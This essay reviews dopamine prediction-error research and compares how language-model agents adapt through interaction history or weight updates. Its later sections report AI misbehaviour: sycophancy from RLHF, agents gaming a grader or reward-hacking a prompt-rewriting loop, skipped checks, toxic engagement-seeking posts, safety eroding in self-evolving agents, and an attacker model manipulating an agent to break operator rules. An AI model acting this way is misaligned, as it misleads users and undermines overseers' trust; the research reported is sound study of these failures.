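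A neuron's probable target in the striatum explained more of this variety than its position in the midbrain, which explained little. Avvisati and colleagues also measured activity in dopamine fibres in four mice. In two regions on the outer side of the striatum, activity rose after a reward the mice fully expected, when the classical error should be zero, but it barely changed in two regions nearer the middle. In a simulation fitted to the recordings, the neurons projecting to the outer regions consistently underestimated the reward, so its arrival kept producing an error. The difference in activity therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the outer regions have a different goal.

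Neurons can also make different predictions about the same reward. *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain* (2025) reports that dopamine neurons in mice discount future rewards at different rates, and that each neuron's rate in one task correlated with its rate in another. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* (2024) reports that different parts of the rat striatum receive prediction errors based on different time horizons.

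Suppose one neuron has a discount factor of 0.9 and another 0.5. For a reward of 1 that is four steps away, they predict about 0.66 and 0.06. For an immediate reward of 0.66, both predict 0.66. The first neuron's prediction is the same in both cases, but the pair of predictions distinguishes the larger, delayed reward from the smaller, immediate one.

Neurons can capture the range of possible reward sizes in a similar way. If a cue leads to either 0 or 10 drops of juice with equal probability, a neuron that learns equally fast from good and bad surprises settles on an estimate of 5. One that learns three times as fast from good surprises settles on 7.5, and one with the opposite bias settles on 2.5.

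*Many Possible Futures* (2025) is the Champalimaud Foundation's own account of an experiment by Margarida Sousa and colleagues. They analysed recordings from dozens of dopamine neurons in mice that smelled odours predicting rewards of different sizes or delays. Some neurons gave more weight to immediate rewards and others to later ones, and some had more optimistic estimates than others. Together, the neurons formed a map of when a reward might arrive and how large it might be. In simulations, agents with such a map adapted better when rewards or their own needs changed.

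### Separate values for food, water and salt

In an earlier experiment, rats learned that one lever came with sweet juice and another with extremely unpleasant salt water. The experimenters then induced a state that mimicked salt deprivation, which the rats had never experienced. The rats immediately approached the salt lever. A standard TD learner would have kept avoiding that lever until it tasted the salt again.

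Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, explain this with a vector reward. The animal learns a separate value Vᵢ for each type of reward, using a separate prediction error, and weights these values by its current needs mᵢ:

V(s) = Σᵢ mᵢVᵢ(s)

Suppose the salt lever has a salt value of 1 and the juice lever has a sugar value of 1. If the weights are −1 for salt and 0.5 for sugar, the rat prefers the juice lever. If deprivation raises the weight on salt to 2, the rat immediately prefers the salt lever, without new learning. Vamplew and colleagues claim the same advantage for artificial agents that learn their objectives separately.

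The direct evidence from neurons is limited. Millidge and colleagues reanalysed recordings of 19 dopamine neurons from one monkey that saw images predicting juice or banana. Some neurons responded more to images predicting banana and others to images predicting juice, in addition to encoding overall value. The rats' behaviour also has other possible explanations, such as planning with a model of what each lever leads to. If an animal's needs never changed, the weighted values would add up to exactly the value a standard TD learner calculates.

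### Learning to repeat an action

Some dopamine signals don't depend on reward. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained mice to choose a left or right port depending on whether a sound was mostly high or low. A fluorescent sensor showed that dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose when the mice moved towards the side opposite the recording site.

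The size of the rise matched an action prediction error, which measures how unexpected an action is in a given situation. If the animal's past behaviour predicts a left turn with probability 0.5 and the animal turns left, the error is 0.5, but if the predicted probability is 0.9, the error is 0.1. The signal shrank as the mice learned, grew when white noise replaced a familiar sound, and didn't respond to unexpectedly large or small rewards.

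Greenstreet and colleagues then used light to trigger dopamine release in this region as the mice made their choices. Over a session, the mice became biased towards the choice paired with dopamine. Triggering the release when the mice learned the outcome had no such effect.

In simulations, a learner with only action prediction errors failed the task because it kept repeating its random choices. A learner with only reward prediction errors succeeded, and one with both learned faster. Results in mice fitted this pattern. Shutting down neurons in the tail of the striatum had no significant effect early in training, but the effect grew once the mice were choosing correctly more than 65 per cent of the time. The action signal is therefore a second teaching signal that doesn't add a second goal. It strengthens habits that reward first established, and could preserve them after they stop being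 useful.

Dopamine also responds to surprises that don't change an animal's reward. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, found that dopamine release in rats tracked errors in predicting neutral cues as well as rewards. Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex*, found that rats' dopamine neurons responded to changes in both the flavour and the amount of a reward. Errors like these could help an animal learn a model of the world, much as Sutton wants an agent to learn from everything it observes.

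### Byrnes's steering subsystem

Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, and a steering subsystem, which consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. The learning subsystem acquires its knowledge during the animal's life. The steering subsystem is largely innate and supplies reward and many other training signals.

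One of Byrnes's arguments concerns a young songbird. The part of its brain that controls singing should get more reward when the song sounds better. But the part that chooses between practising and looking for food needs the reverse, because a bird that sings badly has more reason to practise. Byrnes concludes that the two parts need different rewards. Separate rewards aren't strictly necessary, since a bird with enough foresight could learn that bad practice now leads to better songs later, but learning this would be a hard credit assignment problem.

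Byrnes also argues that some parts of the brain shouldn't learn from reward at all. Suppose a camper wakes up to see a huge spider running towards him. If the unpleasant experience adjusted every connection in his brain to make such experiences less likely, he might learn to camp elsewhere, but he might also learn not to notice spiders. Byrnes argues that the brain avoids this by training perception to predict what the senses will detect, pleasant or not.

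He therefore rejects the claim in *Reward is enough* if it refers to learning within one lifetime. He accepts that evolution produced perception and language by selecting for reproductive success, but considers that obvious.

The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone presents Byrnes's theory in an essay for the magazine Asterisk. He asks how instincts can respond to ideas that evolution couldn't anticipate. For example, people feel ashamed when they make a mistake in front of a scientist they admire, but the steering subsystem has no innate concept of a scientist. Byrnes proposes that the brain has hundreds or thousands of circuits called Thought Assessors, each of which learns to predict a particular innate reaction from the brain's current thoughts. A baby laughs when it senses slight danger but is basically safe, as when someone tickles it. One Thought Assessor learns which thoughts accompany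 laughter, so a joke can later trigger the same reaction.

Marblestone cites songbirds as evidence. Their dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches a tutor's song, and the same circuits suppress the error signals when the bird sings to a mate. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which connect to different compartments of the fly's learning centre. *Models of heterogeneous dopamine signaling in an insect learning and memory center* (2021) compares this arrangement to the one in mammals, where some types of dopamine neuron also have distinct targets.

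Marblestone adds that an unusually large share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This suggests that these regions contain a lot of innate machinery. But they also control reflexes and regulate the body, so it doesn't suggest that most of this machinery produces teaching signals. He acknowledges that Byrnes's theory is "far from validated in its details".

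### From brains to machines

Dopamine neurons can carry different signals and still serve a single objective, as the varied signals in backpropagation do, so their differences don't show that the brain has several objectives. In the vector model, the neurons carry parts of one error, and in the maps of time and size, they encode different predictions about one reward. The reward-bases model keeps objectives separate during learning but adds their values together before the animal chooses.

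*Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* (2019) defends the classical account by separating the prediction-error response, which it describes as fairly uniform across neurons, from activity related to movement, which it describes as much more varied.

Other researchers question whether dopamine carries a prediction error. Dopamine often rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward it has learned to expect, although an accurate prediction should leave no error. Some take this as evidence that dopamine signals value itself. Others have suggested that dopamine related to movement helps start or adjust actions instead of teaching. Greenstreet and colleagues found no such effect on actions when they triggered dopamine release in the tail of the striatum, but this result covers only one region.

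The steady rise could still be a prediction error if the brain also estimates value by planning. Suppose the slowly learned values are still 0, while planning gives the next four positions values of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If the brain averages the two estimates for the next position and subtracts only the slowly learned value of the current position, the errors are 0.125, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.5.

*A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (2025) also provides direct evidence for the classical calculation. Dopamine strengthened the responses of certain striatal neurons to stimuli that had just occurred, and those neurons in turn drove dopamine activity in a pattern close to γV(s′) − V(s). These results show that the circuit can calculate the change in value, but not how much of an animal's learning depends on it.

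Even if Byrnes is right about the brain, the brain's solution may not be the best one for a machine. Dopamine spreads through a volume of tissue, which makes it far less precise than backpropagation. Evolution had many generations to adjust the innate signals, but they can still fail in a new environment, as the human taste for sugar does where sugar is cheap. Marblestone concedes that if large language models can become generally intelligent without a brain-like design, Byrnes's theory is of little use to AI safety. The brain's solution also isn't proven to produce alignment, since human instincts lead to selfishness as well as sympathy.

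The spider argument doesn't depend on these biological details. Whenever a reward depends on what an agent perceives, training its perception on that reward can teach it to misperceive. Language models learn most of what they know by predicting text, which gives them some of the separation Byrnes describes. But RLHF then changes weights that store this knowledge, so a reward for pleasing answers could affect what the model treats as true.

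## How learning from interaction history differs from changing weights

RLHF changes the weights that hold a model's knowledge. An agent can also learn with fixed weights, by reading a record of what it has done and what happened. This leaves its stored knowledge intact, but how it uses the record still depends on the weights.

### Two places to store experience

Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, write an agent's policy as π_θ(a | c), the probability of action a given the context c and the weights θ.

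In history adaptation, only c changes. After an action a and some feedback f, the new context is

c′ = c + (a, f)

where the plus sign means adding to the record. The next action then comes from π_θ(a | c′), with the same θ as before.

In weight-updating RL, the weights change after an attempt with actions a₁, a₂ and so on:

θ′ = θ + α Σₜ Aₜ ∇_θ log π_θ(aₜ | cₜ)

This is the REINFORCE rule written for all the weights at once. Here α is the step size, the advantage Aₜ replaces r − b, and the gradient ∇_θ log π_θ(aₜ | cₜ) contains the factor e for every weight.

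An agent in training often learns in both ways, at different times. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) points out that standard RL fine-tuning changes the weights only between episodes. During an episode, the agent can respond to what it has just observed only through its context.

### One failed database query

Suppose a user asks an assistant for each customer's unpaid total. The assistant writes a query that uses a column named customer_name, but the column is called client_name, so the database returns the error "no such column: customer_name".

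With history adaptation, the error message goes into the context. The assistant can then list the database's columns, find client_name and write a query that works. If it saves the name, it can get the next request right on the first try.

Outcome-based RL uses only the low score. Suppose the assistant gave customer_name a probability of 90 per cent, cust_name 8 per cent and client_name 2 per cent. If, for simplicity, we apply the update directly to the three numbers that the network converts into these probabilities, with an advantage of −1 and a step size of 0.1, the probabilities become 89.85, 8.13 and 2.02 per cent. The failed name is slightly less likely, but most of the probability it lost went to cust_name, which is also wrong, because the score doesn't indicate which name is right. As with the invoice function, the correct parts of the attempt also become less likely.

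Many such updates can still teach the assistant a general habit. If it trains on hundreds of databases with different column names, no single name earns a reward consistently, but listing the columns before writing a query does. The weights can then store this habit, which works on any database, whereas the note records a fact about only one.

Detailed feedback can also teach the wrong lesson quickly. In one task used by Mirtaheri and colleagues, an agent had to sort loans into Gold and Non-Gold and count each group. It found 16 and 154, but the grader rejected the answer because 154 wasn't in the first row. The request hadn't specified an order. In one series of runs, all sixteen attempts at this task failed. If they all received the same reward, GRPO would learn nothing from them. An agent that read the grader's feedback could swap the rows and pass, but it would have learned a quirk of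 the grader instead of anything the user wanted.

### What each method costs

| | History adaptation | Weight-updating RL |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Anything the model can read | Numbers, though a method may calculate them from text |
| Speed | Can affect the next action | Needs a batch of attempts and a training step |
| Persistence | Lasts while the agent can read the record | Lasts until further training changes it |
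| Capacity | The length of the context | All the trainable weights, but lessons can interfere |
| Running cost | The model processes the record whenever it uses it | Training is expensive, but later use costs nothing extra |
| Reversibility | Delete an entry | Restore an old copy, losing every later lesson too |
| Inspection | A person can read the record | A person has to test the model or analyse its network |

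The two kinds of learning usually use different feedback, but they don't have to. SDPO converts error messages into weight updates, and a developer can give a frozen model only scores. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) also separates the feedback an agent uses to update its record from the objective of its task. An error message, for example, can help the agent without being something it should maximise or minimise.

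Learning quickly matters most when each attempt is slow. *VLRLA* (Shi, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on robots that adapt after deployment, reports that collecting enough attempts for a weight update takes tens of minutes to hours and a lot of human effort. Such updates also usually require someone to tune the training settings for each task.

Context can hold only a limited interaction history. Mirtaheri and colleagues compare two rules for what to do when the record of past episodes is full. One drops the oldest episodes to make room for new ones, so the agent forgets early lessons. The other stops adding episodes, so the agent can't record later changes, such as a renamed column. Weights have no such cut-off, but an update that helps with one task can make the agent worse at another.

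Using a long interaction history also takes more computation. If the assistant reads 20,000 tokens of history for each of 1,000 requests, it processes 20 million extra tokens, unless the developer uses caching to avoid some of that work. A weight update takes more computation at first, but the assistant doesn't have to reread the history for each request.

Deleting a false entry doesn't always undo its effects, because any later notes the assistant based on it remain. A person who can read the record may also misjudge what the model learned from it. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Min and colleagues, which found that much of the benefit of examples in a prompt comes from showing the format and the possible labels. Someone reading the prompt might assume the model had learned from the answers instead.

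### Learning to use a history

A network can't use a record of past interactions unless it can interpret it. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) used reinforcement learning to train this ability. Their agent is a recurrent network, which carries a set of numbers called a hidden state from each step to the next. At every step it also receives its last action and reward. A trial consists of several episodes in the same environment. The hidden state carries over between episodes but resets when a new trial begins in a different environment.

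Training maximises the total reward for the whole trial, which makes early exploration worthwhile. Suppose slot machine A always pays 0.5, while machine B has an equal chance in each trial of paying 1 on every pull or 0 on every pull. Without memory, an agent earns an average of 5 from ten pulls, whichever machine it chooses. An agent with memory can try B first and switch to A if B pays nothing. It earns 10 in half of the trials and 4.5 in the other half, for an average of 7.25. The extra 2.25 comes from using the history, so weight updates that raise the trial's reward will train the network to use it.

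Duan and colleagues tested this on slot machines with unknown odds. With 5 machines and 10 pulls, the network earned an average of 6.7, equal to the best of the human-designed strategies, while random choice earned 5.0. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, it earned 438.9, compared with 463.7 for an approximation of the Gittins index, a strategy with strong theoretical guarantees. But the same kind of network matched that approximation's performance when they trained it to imitate the strategy. So the network's memory was good enough, but reward-based training had failed to find the best way to use it.

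*Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the weight updates in RL² as slow learning and the changes in the hidden state as fast adaptation. The weight updates stop when training ends, but the hidden state starts adapting again in each new environment. This is a concrete example of the continual adaptation that Abel and colleagues call for in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*.

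Algorithm Distillation teaches the same ability by imitation. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, ran ordinary reinforcement learning on many separate tasks and saved each agent's full learning history. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each action from the history before it. Because the agents improved as they trained, the transformer had to predict that improvement to predict their actions well.

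Laskin and colleagues then froze the transformer's weights and gave it new tasks. In one, the agent starts in the middle of a dark room, laid out as a 9-by-9 grid, and has 20 steps to find an invisible goal. It knows only its position and whether it has received a reward. The transformer improved from one episode to the next, and it needed less experience than the algorithm it had imitated. The context has to cover several episodes for this to work, because a single episode doesn't show improvement. Training on expert behaviour alone worked poorly on a slot-machine task, since an expert's record doesn't show how to get from bad choices to good ones.

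The improvement in a history can come from human corrections instead of a reinforcement learning algorithm. Shi and colleagues also built histories by having a person correct a robot for none of an episode, then the first third, then the first two thirds, and finally all of it. In that order, the episodes look like a robot learning its task, and a network can learn to continue the trend.

Language models get much of their ability to use history from predicting text, in which a corrected program often follows an error message. One theory is that they do something like Bayesian inference, adjusting the probability of each explanation according to how well it predicts the evidence. Suppose the assistant initially assigns a 90 per cent probability to customer_name existing, and the error message is 100 times more likely if it doesn't. The message then lowers that probability to about 8 per cent.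 In the calculation above, a weight update after the same failure lowered the probability of choosing that name by only 0.15 percentage points.

### Is reading a context a kind of weight update?

Some researchers argue that a transformer reading examples behaves as if it had trained on them. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) presents evidence that transformers trained on many small prediction problems learn to perform a version of gradient descent on the examples in their context without changing their own weights.

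Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove a more general result. In a transformer, an attention layer combines information from the context and passes its output to a second network, whose first step multiplies it by a weight matrix W. Let A(x) be the attention output for a token x alone, and A(C, x) the output when the model also reads the context C. The context then has exactly the same effect as adding this matrix to W:

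ΔW = W[A(C, x) − A(x)]A(x)ᵀ ÷ ‖A(x)‖²

With single numbers in place of matrices, suppose W is 3 and the context raises the attention output from 2 to 5, so their product rises from 6 to 15. Without the context, a weight of 7.5 would give the same product, because 7.5 × 2 is also 15. The context therefore has the same effect as adding 4.5 to the weight.

But that change works only for this token. If the context raises another token's attention output from 4 to 5, the equivalent weight is 3.75, a change of only 0.75. Dherin and colleagues therefore conclude that, in general, no fixed change to the weights can reproduce a context exactly. However, they fit a single change to as many as 100 inputs in a one-layer transformer, and it also approximated the context's effect on new inputs.

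They add that the computer never calculates ΔW. Adding tokens one at a time produces a sequence of such changes, which they write as gradient descent, but they concede that any sequence of changes can be written this way with a suitably chosen loss. Their comparison with real training is better evidence that the changes amount to learning. In a transformer built for simple prediction problems, the implicit changes reduced the error much as fine-tuning did and pointed in similar directions. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the theorem to more realistic transformers, but it also tests the theorem only on simple prediction problems.

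Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, doubt that in-context learning works like gradient descent in language models trained on ordinary text. One well-known proof relies on hand-built weights that, in LLaMa-7B, would require more than 99.99 per cent of the entries in some matrices to be zero. The real matrices contain far fewer zeros. Gradient descent on a whole batch also gives the same result whatever the order of the examples, but reordering the examples in a prompt can change a language model's answer. Shen and colleagues confirmed this difference on LLaMa-7B with ten orderings of eight examples.

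This evidence counts against the claim that the implicit change is an ordinary training step towards solving the task. It is compatible with Dherin and colleagues' weaker result, an equation that holds for any context, including one whose order matters. Another possible explanation is that larger models rely mainly on a few attention components that carry a compact representation of the task, a finding cited in *When Context Sticks* (2026).

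Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, make a similar argument about reward. Suppose the context contains earlier answers y₁, y₂ and so on, with scores r₁, r₂ and so on. Kaneko and Baldwin construct an attention layer that shifts the model's internal state by

(η/N) Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)yᵢ

where N is the number of answers, r̄ is their average score and η sets the size of the shift. If one database query scored 1 and two others scored 0, the state moves towards the first and away from the other two, as the weights do in REINFORCE. The match is exact only in a simplified model, and the construction shows what attention can do, not what trained models actually do. The shift also disappears when the scores leave the context.

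### Hard cases for the definition

Updating a recurrent network's hidden state counts as history adaptation because the weights stay fixed. The hidden state is no easier for a person to read than the weights, so history adaptation does not require a readable record, though having one is a common advantage.

The definition is hard to apply to "fast weights", which a network changes during use to store recent experience. Shi and colleagues mention RoboTTT, a robot system that compresses its context into fast weights by training them while the robot works. These weights serve as memory, but a training rule changes them, so applying the definition requires specifying which weights stay fixed.

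A memory file is a form of history adaptation because it changes behaviour only when the agent reads it. This is true even if the file lasts for years and affects thousands of conversations.

Rewards can also shape a prompt. In *Context Training with Active Information Seeking* (2026), one language model attempts tasks, a reward function scores the results, and another model uses the attempts and scores to rewrite the first model's context. This is still history adaptation, but it can lead to reward hacking even when the weights are frozen. For example, if the score counts queries that run without an error, the second model might write "when unsure, return an empty table".

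An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while leaving the original model unchanged. Mirtaheri and colleagues used adapters of rank 32. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, such an adapter adds two thin matrices with about 262,000 weights in total, or 1.6 per cent as many as the original. A company could train an adapter for each user with reinforcement learning and delete it on request, as it could a memory file. Training the adapter is still weight-updating RL, because the lessons would remain in its weights even if the company deleted every record they came from. The company also couldn't easily remove one lesson and keep the rest.

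Context distillation trains a model to give the same answers without a prompt that it previously gave with one. This turns adaptation to history into a weight update, which counts as RL only if a reward guides it. Distillation can also remove useful limits on where a lesson applies. For example, a note may record that client_name is the right column in one database, but after distillation the assistant may use that name in others.

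SDPO distils feedback in a similar way and, like on-policy distillation, does not account for a choice's later effects. In a two-step problem from *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026), updates that omit the later effect leave the average reward at 1/3, while an update that includes it raises the average to 2/5.

### Reward still shapes how an agent uses its history

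Reward may have shaped the weights that an agent uses to interpret its history. In RL², reward trained the network to use its hidden state. Algorithm Distillation trains a transformer by imitation, but in Laskin and colleagues' experiments the agents it imitated had learned from reward, so the transformer copied how they responded to reward.

An agent may also have to use its interaction history to correct expectations it learned in training. In one of Laskin and colleagues' tests, odd-numbered slot machines were better 95 per cent of the time during training, but even-numbered ones were better 95 per cent of the time in the test. Algorithm Distillation handled the reversal better than RL², although both could adapt when the test resembled their training.

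Suppose two RLHF-trained assistants have identical records of a user who became annoyed when the assistant pointed out a bug. An assistant that was rewarded in training for pleasing people may stop mentioning bugs, while one that was rewarded for working code may explain the next bug more tactfully. Their contexts are the same, so the difference comes from the weights. Better feedback in the context can give an RLHF-trained model information that no score could, but how it responds still depends partly on the reward model used to train it.

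Reward doesn't influence a model trained only to predict text, unless the model's context includes scores or a prompt that someone optimised for reward. But such a model is open to Sutton's objection that imitation gives a model no goal. For example, after a long record of failed queries, the most likely continuation may be another failed query.

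## Experiments that compare the two ways of adapting

Mirtaheri and colleagues compared history adaptation and weight updates directly and found that rereading past attempts helped an agent much more than training on them. Other experiments have favoured weight updates. Much of the disagreement seems to come from the kind of feedback each method received, not just from where the agent stored it.

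### One small model in four environments

Mirtaheri and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, on 109 tasks in four environments. The model had to fix bugs in the Python library xarray, manage files through simulated apps, measure temperatures and melting points in a text-based laboratory, and repair faulty queries to a financial database. The tasks in each environment arrived one at a time, and the researchers repeated the experiment with five different task orders.

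The agent made 16 attempts at each new task, and only these counted towards its score. It then adapted, made one or two more rounds of 16 attempts at the same task to gain experience, and moved on to the next task. The score therefore measures how much earlier tasks helped with a task the agent hadn't seen. The agent learned only from its own attempts and from feedback such as the number of tests passed.

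In the history versions, the agent reread complete records of earlier attempts, up to about 76,000 tokens. The version with the highest average kept only successful attempts and stopped adding new ones when the record was full. The table shows success rates in per cent, and its history figures come from that version.

| Adaptation | xarray bugs | Apps | Laboratory | Database | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
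| None | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| SDPO | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| GRPO | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| History | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| History and SDPO | 35.2 | 76.8 | 50.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
| History and GRPO | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

Even the weakest of the four history versions averaged 43.5 per cent, well above GRPO alone. A short record was enough to help, since on the xarray bugs that version's record was full after about three tasks and it still solved 35.6 per cent.

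Adding GRPO to the best history version raised the mean by only 2.2 points. The mean rose by 0.4 to 6.7 points in four of the five task orders and fell by 0.6 in the fifth. The evidence that GRPO helps is stronger for the weakest history version, where the gain was 6.3 points and success rose in all 20 combinations of environment and task order. GRPO also improved the best history version in two extra environments, by 6.4 and 4.3 points, but each had only one task order.

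### Fewer lookups, but fewer checks

Mirtaheri and colleagues also examined what the agents did on each turn. With history, the agents searched the code less, almost stopped looking up how the apps' interfaces worked, and surveyed the laboratory less often. This saved effort because a repository's layout changes little from one bug to the next.

But the agent also skipped checks that each new task needed. On the database tasks, it increasingly submitted a repair without running any queries first. It solved more of these tasks than the unadapted agent but also submitted more wrong answers, because fewer of its attempts ran out of turns before it submitted anything.

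Adding GRPO brought back much of the checking without the lookups. On later database tasks, agents with GRPO ran queries more often under all four history versions. In the other environments, they were more likely to rerun a test after editing code and to read data back after changing it. One task was to split a $119 electricity bill between four people and send payment requests. With history alone, the agent passed in 10 of 16 attempts and inspected the final data in 6 per cent. In one failed attempt, it asked each roommate for $31.25 instead of $29.75 and finished without looking at what it had sent. With GRPO added, it passed all 16 attempts and inspected the final data in 44 per cent.

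A likely explanation is that a record of past successes shows what worked but doesn't penalise the agent for leaving out a step. GRPO does penalise this if attempts without the step fail more often. However, the experiment doesn't prove that checking caused the higher scores. On one database task, agents with history and GRPO ran a query in all 16 attempts and passed twice, while agents with history and SDPO never ran one and passed six times. In one of the failed GRPO attempts, neither the test query nor the final answer had a rule for records with identical times. The query returned a total of 9 and no error, so running it didn't reveal the flaw.

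SDPO restored checking less consistently. Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that its self-teacher, which also relies on context, may teach the same shortcuts the model takes when it reads its history.

These results come from one small model and streams of only 21 to 44 tasks. Short streams probably favour history, which takes effect sooner than weight updates. On the database tasks, the longest stream, GRPO alone did slightly better than any version with history alone. By the end of that stream, a record that dropped its oldest episodes held only about 19 of the 43 earlier tasks. Longer streams might therefore favour weight updates, but good summaries of old attempts might offset this, and the experiment used only unedited records. The comparison between GRPO and SDPO is also uneven, because for each task GRPO made eight weight updates from 32 attempts and SDPO made three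 from 48.

### Resisting an attacker

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) found that weight updates worked much better than history in an experiment on resisting manipulation. The agent, Qwen3-8B, had to follow several rules from its operator while another model sent up to three messages designed to make it break one. The attacking model learned from each result. After 100 scenarios, the agent resisted 75.2 per cent of the time with SDPO and 49.0 per cent with PPO. With history it resisted only 24.1 per cent of the time, slightly less than the 27.2 per cent of an agent that hadn't adapted at all. These figures include scenarios the agent had already practised on. On scenarios that were still new, it resisted 61.2 per cent of the time with SDPO and 28.3 per cent with history.

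The two experiments required different kinds of learning. An agent fixing xarray bugs can reuse facts, such as which file contains a function. The attack scenarios combined rules in new ways each time, so facts about old scenarios were of little use. The agent needed a general habit of putting the operator's rules above the user's requests. The attacker also kept changing its methods, which made old examples less relevant.

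The history agent also had poorer material to learn from. Its record was limited to 20,000 tokens and contained the attacker's messages, the verdicts and some written feedback, but not the agent's own replies. The agent therefore had no full example of a good reply, whereas SDPO's teacher could see a successful one and Mirtaheri and colleagues' agent could reread entire successful attempts.

Fallah and colleagues also got more out of each attempt by keeping recent attempts in a pool, so that each could contribute to many updates. With REINFORCE++, a descendant of REINFORCE, the final score was 31.2 per cent when attempts left the pool after one update and 43.9 per cent when they stayed for 25. When they stayed for 50, training with REINFORCE++ collapsed because the policy had changed too much since the agent made them, but SDPO still worked.

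SDPO was the best method here but did worse than no adaptation in the four-environment experiment. Task length may be part of the reason. A single reply to an attack is fairly easy to correct with hindsight. In a 40-turn task, a teacher that has seen the solution may favour skipping exploration that the student still needs.

### Learning from people's corrections

In *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction*, Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) had 30 people work with agents on 20 tasks each, either writing abstracts for research papers or making charts. Participants could message the agent, edit its work directly, change its plan or correct the grading criteria. For ten participants, a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, turned this feedback into notes and procedures for the agent's context.

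For another ten people, the feedback changed the agent's weights through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one without training a separate reward model. The preferred answer was the final version after the person's corrections, and the rejected one was the agent's first attempt. The remaining ten worked with an agent that didn't adapt.

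Both ways of adapting improved the agent's first attempts at later tasks, measured by the share of the person's criteria they met. When the agent adapted through notes in its context, the share rose from 81.7 to 85.4 per cent for abstracts and from 77.0 to 86.9 per cent for charts. When it adapted through its weights, the share rose from 82.8 to 86.5 per cent for abstracts and from 69.0 to 81.1 per cent for charts. The agent with adapted weights had no notes to reread, so it needed 62.6 per cent fewer input tokens than the agent with notes for abstracts and 88.3 per cent fewer for charts. It also wrote slightly less than the unadapted agent, while the agent with notes wrote more.

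Different people tested the two routes, and the chart-making agents started from different scores, so the experiment can't show which route improves quality more. The token savings also don't account for the compute used in training. Still, weight adaptation produced gains similar to those from context within 20 tasks, but GRPO didn't in Mirtaheri and colleagues' experiment. One reason may be that each session supplied a complete corrected answer, which is instructive feedback, whereas GRPO used only scores.

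### Rewriting the prompt

A difference in feedback also complicates a result that favours adapting through context. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared GRPO with a method that improves an agent's instructions without changing its weights. A language model reads a few attempts with their scores and any written feedback, such as compiler errors, and proposes new instructions. If these score higher on the same few tasks, the method keeps them and tests them more widely. It continues from any instructions that do best on at least one problem, not just the best overall, so that the search is less likely to get stuck.

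Across six sets of tasks, new instructions raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 45.2 to 54.9 per cent, while GRPO raised it to 48.9. GRPO used 24,000 attempts on each set, and the method that wrote the instructions used at most about 7,100. GRPO scored higher only on competition mathematics from AIME 2025, by 38.0 to 32.0 per cent, perhaps because general instructions help little with an unfamiliar problem.

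In this comparison, the context was adapted using written feedback, while the weights were adapted using only scores. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of where an agent stores a lesson from the effect of how much information the feedback contains. SDPO would be a fairer comparison because it also uses written feedback, but it appeared only in 2026. The method could also revisit a fixed set of training tasks before the final test, whereas a deployed agent often sees each task once and has to perform while it learns.

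One advantage of instructions over weights is that they can be moved between different models. Instructions developed with Qwen3-8B raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini from 53.0 to 62.0 per cent.

### Robots with altered histories

Shi and colleagues tested the effect of history more directly by changing what a simulated robot remembered while keeping its weights fixed. With its normal memory, the robot succeeded more often over successive episodes. When they erased the memory, its success rate stayed near zero. When they repeatedly supplied only the record of the first episode, the rate rose once and then levelled off, so the robot needed new experience to keep improving. The near-zero result probably exaggerates the value of history, though, because the network had learned to act with a memory and might fail without one for that reason alone.

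A record from one run also raised initial success in another run with a different layout, from about 55 to 70 per cent on one task and from about 65 to 85 per cent on another.

Another version of the system averaged 63.4 per cent over 12 simulated tasks, compared with 60.0 for GRPO and 50.9 for the original robot model. But its weights had already been trained to use history, on records of reinforcement learning in six of those tasks. On the other six, it averaged 60.6 per cent, about level with GRPO's 60.8.

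In a test with a real robot, the instruction was to put a power adapter "into the plate", but it didn't specify which of two plates was correct. The robot received a reward of 1 for the correct plate and 0 for anything else. Its success rate rose once the first reward was in its memory.

### Unsafe behaviour with unchanged weights

In 2024, Alexander Pan and colleagues described in-context reward hacking, in which a model with fixed weights uses feedback to pursue an objective and causes harmful side effects. One of their examples is an agent that tries to increase engagement on Twitter. It reads its earlier posts and makes the next ones more controversial, which increases both engagement and toxicity.

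In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents that improve themselves through experience and found that safe behaviour can deteriorate as memories accumulate over many tasks. Agents also introduced security flaws when they created and reused their own tools. These problems appeared even in agents built on leading models of the time, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

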